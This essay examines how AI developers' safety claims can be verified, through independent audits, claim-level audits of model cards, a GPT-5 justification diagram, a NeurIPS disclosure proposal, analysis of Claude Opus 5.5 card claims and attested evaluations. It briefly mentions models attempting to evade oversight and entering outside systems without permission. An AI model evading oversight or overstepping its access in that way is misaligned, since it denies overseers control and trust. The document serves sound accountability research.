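*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes independent reviewers with deep access. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. The auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against confidential material, including the model's internals, training records and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. That scope would have covered the test environments that failed in July, which an audit of one finished model might have left out.

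The proposal has four assurance levels. At the first, which the proposal describes as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. At the fourth, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

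The authors want auditors to disclose financial relationships with the companies they audit, to protect their independence. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting their new jobs. A separate body would accredit auditors and could remove bad ones. The authors also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company under review. Several authors work for organisations that evaluate models and could gain business from the plan, but these authors also know from experience how developers limit access.

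Audit findings would list the assumptions behind them and expire when those assumptions no longer held. This would suit alignment claims particularly well, since a model may gain new tools or start working in unfamiliar settings soon after release. Companies would still have to give auditors enough information. At the first level, a company that chose which internal transcripts to share could leave out the worst ones, and the auditor might have no way of knowing.

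## 2026: audits of cards claim by claim

Completeness scores measure how many topics a card covers, so they can't show whether evidence could disprove any of its claims. In 2026 several researchers examined the support for individual claims in developers' documents. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists two such audits, by Chaudhury and by Mahule. Both are about "verifiability", but their headline percentages measure different things.

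### Two audits and what they counted

Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could validate a claim using only the information the developer released with it. The audit rates 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators on six fields concerning reproducibility. Only 21% were directly verifiable, which works out to 13 claims.

Chaudhury presents this as a proof of concept, and it is too small to be much more than that. If the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%. The result also depends heavily on how a few borderline sentences are rated. A second rater who added five claims to the "directly verifiable" group would raise the figure to 30%, and one who removed five would lower it to 13%.

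In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same benchmarks. The audit uses a three-point scale aligned with the policy of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The middle column below is 100% minus the two percentages that Mahule reports.

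| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of all claims that are well supported. That is almost exactly the interval for 412 unrelated claims. But the claims come from 92 documents, and someone who documents one test carefully probably documents the next one carefully too. With about 4.5 claims per document and a correlation of 0.3 between claims in the same document, the variance would roughly double:

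1 + (4.5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.05

The interval would then be about 31% to 45%. The correlation of 0.3 is a guess, but any positive correlation means the published interval is too narrow.

The 38.1% figure also includes HELM reports, which an outside evaluator writes specifically to report on testing. Their claims are probably better supported than those in developers' cards, and if so, the figure for cards alone is lower.

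The audits' figures of 38% for supported claims and 21% for claims outsiders can verify can't be combined into one finding about developers, because a claim can be well supported and still impossible for an outsider to check. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, describes a trial with 800 novices in 40 pages, including the procedure, the results and the graders' instructions. This is strong support, but outsiders can't repeat the trial without the version of Heron that had its refusal training removed. The reverse also happens. The developer might write that Heron 2.1 answers at least 90% of a public question set correctly and attach the code, but report no result. Anyone could check that claim in an afternoon, although the card contains no evidence for it.

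The results also depend on which claims the auditor picks. Both audits average about four claims per document, while a single long system card can contain more than 70. An auditor who picks benchmark scores will find more claims that outsiders can check than one who picks conclusions about safety. Moshood and colleagues' figure comes to 52% if a claim counts as checkable when outsiders could check it by prompting the product. All three percentages could be correct, but none of them measures how many of the claims in cards are true.

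### From evidence to conclusion in the GPT-5 card

Examining one card in detail can show where a particular argument is weak, which a percentage can't. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, does this for OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5. The researchers treated the card as an engineering specification, which lists the requirements a product must meet. OpenAI had not written such a list, so they derived the requirements from its claims.

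Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and one in machine learning, marked every statement about what the system could or couldn't do and every threat that OpenAI said it had reduced. They then met with a third expert, a specialist in safety-critical systems, for about ten hours over three weeks. The three agreed on 74 claims and 22 requirements. The researchers don't report a rate of agreement, so readers can't tell how much the annotators' first lists differed.

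The researchers also had to define some of OpenAI's terms. OpenAI had defined "deception" and "jailbreak" in the card, but the researchers wrote their own definition of "violent attack" and took one for sycophantic behaviour (flattering users or agreeing with them instead of reasoning independently) from Wikipedia. A team using other definitions could have found that the same evidence supported different requirements.

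The evidence was very uneven. Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned chemical and biological capabilities, while fairness and multilingual ability had one each. The requirement on emotional dependence on the model amounted to a promise of further research, which no result about GPT-5 could contradict.

Khuu and colleagues then drew the route from evidence to conclusion as a "justification diagram". It has boxes for the evidence, for the strategy that uses it, and for the conclusion. The simplest one in the study is:

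> BBQ benchmark result → benchmarking model biases → GPT-5 is fair

BBQ is the set of questions about stereotypes that Anthropic used for Claude 2. A low rate of stereotyped answers is some evidence of fairness, but a model could do well on BBQ and still give worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect. OpenAI did not define fairness in the card, so a reader can't tell whether that would count as unfair. Khuu and colleagues also note that other researchers had to add questions to a Korean version of BBQ to cover social biases specific to Korea.

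Under the diagram's formal rule, a conclusion fails if its evidence box is empty, but any result in the box is enough to complete the diagram. "GPT-5 is fair" therefore passes, though a critical reader would demand more. The method helps people find weak inferences, but they still have to judge those inferences themselves.

It is most useful in the study for the much larger argument about weapons. OpenAI discusses chemical and biological risks under one heading, but the diagram separates them and shows that OpenAI investigated the chemical risks less, which a reader might otherwise miss. For biology, OpenAI relied on safeguards and three further lines of argument about how much the model helps people. For chemistry, it relied on the same safeguards and a single threshold assessment. Half of all the evidence in the diagram concerns safeguards, and both branches depend on it. An outsider who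 found a reliable way past the filter would damage both arguments and leave the chemical one with only the threshold assessment.

There are two reasons to be careful with this reconstruction. First, the researchers phrased the requirement as "little to no" chemical or biological capability, but the argument relies heavily on safeguards, which a model without that capability wouldn't need. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in this area a month earlier, so it was probably arguing that GPT-5 was safe to release despite its abilities. Second, one box cites the existence of a special model for trusted experts as evidence about how much GPT-5 helps experts, although the existence of a product is not a test result. This second problem could be a gap in OpenAI's argument or a misreading by the researchers, who acknowledge that they would need to interview the card's writers to learn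 whether they accept the list of requirements.

Several requirements also depend on definitions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so a reader has to check two documents against each other. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes the same difficulty with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. The short model card states that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, while a separate report explains how Google defines those levels and how it tested for them. The self-published essay is one person's reading of eight documents and gives no scores. Samadi reasonably argues that splitting the material is fine if readers can easily get from one document to the other, but is a problem when only the short one circulates.

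### A proposed standard for conference papers

Auditors of published cards have to work with what the developer chose to release. In a May 2026 preprint, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose intervening earlier, when researchers submit papers to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Researchers would have to list each safety claim about a frontier model and the material needed to evaluate it.

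The rule would cover any paper that makes safety claims about a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It would also cover any paper that reports a test for help with weapons, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the result. The second condition would stop authors from avoiding scrutiny by using a small but dangerous model or by reporting that they found nothing.

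For each claim, the authors would choose one of the three tiers of access mentioned in the first section. An appendix illustrates them with claims about an invented model:

| Tier | Example | Who sees the evidence | What the claim may support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety training changed the refusal rate on a public set of prompts from 71% to 94% | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
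| Controlled | The model does not exceed a "medium uplift" level on 2,400 private prompts about weapons | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Ninety days of monitoring showed no escalation of incidents | Nobody outside | Background only |

In the paper's first example, training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. The mistake is harmless, and readers can catch it because the example includes both numbers.

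Authors would also write a scope statement for every claim, identifying the version they tested, the setting, which parts of the surrounding system were switched on, and sources of uncertainty such as evaluation awareness. Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier. An author who kept material private without a good reason might have to revise the paper or weaken the claim, and one who acted in bad faith could have the paper rejected.

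The first year would need only the list of claims and a five-question checklist. Starting there is sensible because both are easier to introduce than the confidential panel and don't depend on it. The panel would begin with a pilot in the second year, examining at most five papers because NeurIPS doesn't have the secure facilities or legal agreements for more. It would have five to seven members, drawn from universities and government AI institutes. Members would step aside if they had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years.

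The checklist's five questions cover whether a paper makes a safety claim, which tier applies, whether the authors have supplied the prompts and scoring rules, what the scope is, and whether the numbers have confidence intervals. None covers which result would have refuted the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues list a threshold and its rationale among the materials needed to evaluate a red-team summary, so a sixth question about refutation would fit their own reasoning.

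Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies would not simply publish elsewhere, because they want the prestige of peer review and regulators give it weight. This may be true of research papers, but it is much less convincing for system cards, which companies already publish without peer review. The standard would reach cards mainly through the papers they cite, unless developers chose to adopt the same list of claims. That would take little work, because developers already know which version they tested and who has seen the evidence.

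### Two claims from the Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the executive summary of the model's system card, the company claims that its own measurements show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops AI, and that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". The table shows an audit of both claims as worded in the summary.

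| | Twofold acceleration | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Version | No single model, since the company's pace depends on every model its staff use | An "overall assessment" set out in an August report, before Opus 5.5 came out |
| Protocol | Internal measures of pace, with an estimate of how much AI contributed | The argument in the August 2026 Risk Report, together with tests of the new model |
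| Result | The measures don't show a twofold acceleration | "Low" |
| Threshold | 2×, sustained | The boundary between "low" and the next rating up |
| Falsification condition | Measures showing that AI doubled the pace for long enough to count as "sustained" | Evidence that puts the risk above that boundary |
| Who could rerun it | Anthropic, or someone with its internal records | Nobody can rerun a judgement, but a reviewer with the full evidence could repeat the reasoning |

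The first claim is easier to refute because it contains a number. It is also narrower than it may seem, because Anthropic writes only that its measures do not show the acceleration. That could be true even if the acceleration happened and the measures were too crude to detect it.

Measuring the pace is only half of the task, because the claim concerns the part of any speed-up that AI caused. Companies also speed up by hiring people and buying computers. One way to separate the two is

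AI's contribution = observed increase in pace / increase expected without AI

In an invented example, a company develops models 2.4 times as fast as it used to. If more staff and computers would have made it 1.5 times as fast anyway, AI's contribution is 1.6×, which is below the threshold. If they would have made it only 1.1 times as fast, AI's contribution is about 2.2×, which is above it. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have been without AI, so that speed has to be estimated, and an outsider needs to see the estimate as much as the measurements.

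Stories about spectacular gains on single tasks don't settle the matter either. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*]

If half of the work becomes ten times as fast, the work as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as fast, and if 60% does, about 2.2 times. An engineer at Anthropic could truthfully report writing code ten times as fast without contradicting the card, but a small increase in the share of work that AI speeds up could still take the company past the threshold.

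Anthropic adds that external testing produced findings consistent with its conclusion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the evaluators who tested the model before release. Their tests are relevant because a model that fails at research tasks is unlikely to be doubling a company's pace. But consistency is weak evidence here, because the same result on a test of the model's skill could fit a speed-up of 1.2× or 1.9×. Measuring the company's pace would require its project records.

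Anthropic has a good reason to measure its own pace of research. Writing about the previous model in *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that the company was "going on vibes". Once models pass all the available tests, directly measuring the pace of research gives better evidence than another benchmark, because it is much closer to what people are worried about. But this evidence is also the hardest for outsiders to get. A precise definition of the measure would let them criticise the method but not recalculate the result. To have the result checked, Anthropic would have to show an auditor the underlying records, as an author would under the controlled tier of the NeurIPS proposal.

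The claim about misalignment includes no number, so "low" could mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million. Unless outsiders know the upper limit of "low", they can't show that any particular finding contradicts the claim. Anthropic refers readers to the August Risk Report, which is the place to look for a definition.

Anthropic has changed its alignment risk rating in response to evidence. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, it still described the risk of Claude Fable 5 as very low. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised the rating one step, to "low rather than very low", and explained that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that its assessment "remains" low, so a reader who saw only that card could miss how recent the change was.

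Outsiders can't use the test scores to predict the next change in the stated risk. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 has the best results of any model so far on its automated behavioural audit, which runs through thousands of simulated scenarios, yet the stated risk is higher than it was for Fable 5 in July. This is defensible because the rating reflects both the scores and doubts about whether tests predict real behaviour. Anthropic also says it has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and that the testing still has limits. But a reader can't work out the rating from the audit, and so can't tell whether a worse score next time would change it.

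A numerical definition of "low" would help less than it seems to. Suppose Anthropic put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand per year, and a critic put it at one in ten. After a year without a catastrophe, Anthropic would have been 99.9% confident of that outcome and the critic 90%. The evidence favours Anthropic by a factor of only 1.1. Waiting for a catastrophe to settle the question is obviously not an option, so the claim also needs conditions about events that would come earlier. With invented figures, it might read:

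> We put the risk below one in a thousand per year. We will raise this rating if one of our models enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, or if monitoring finds more than five attempts to evade oversight per million tasks.

People outside the company could sometimes detect the first event, because the organisation the model entered might notice. They would depend on Anthropic or an auditor to report the second. Critics could dispute both figures, and might think five attempts is far too many. But everyone would know in advance that an incident like those disclosed in July would require a change in the rating.

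Outside review of this claim may still be feasible, even though the claim gives no number. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic's April 2026 policy commits it to giving external reviewers private versions of its risk reports. These reviewers could state publicly which finding would have changed the rating.

### Proving that a test took place

Some engineers want to replace part of this trust with technical proof. Seth and Sankarapu cite several proposals, including *Attestable audits* (2025) by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues. It relies on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. In a typical design, the developer loads the encrypted model, an evaluator loads the encrypted questions, and both agree on the program that will run the test. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of each file, runs the program,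 and signs a statement that links the fingerprints to the score. Anyone can check the signature without seeing the model or the questions. Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. These depend less on trusting the chip's manufacturer but take far more computing power. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to produce this kind of evidence.

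A signed score would rule out an invented number and help with the problem of secret biological tests. It wouldn't show that the questions measured the right skill or that the testers had used good prompts and tools. Customers would also need evidence that the model with that fingerprint is the one answering them. A developer could also run the test repeatedly and publish only the most favorable score. If a model has a 20% chance of scoring below the danger threshold on any one run, the chance that it does so at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The evaluator could prevent this by registering the number of runs beforehand or having the processor log all of them. *Don't Trust the Process* argues more generally that technical verification methods leave loopholes for dishonest developers.

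Attestation would do little to verify either of the Opus 5.5 claims. A processor could certify that Anthropic had calculated its pace of development correctly from a set of records, but not that the records were complete or that the estimate of progress without AI was reasonable. For the claim that misalignment risk is low, it could certify the scores used in the judgement, but people would still have to judge the argument that those scores show the risk is low.
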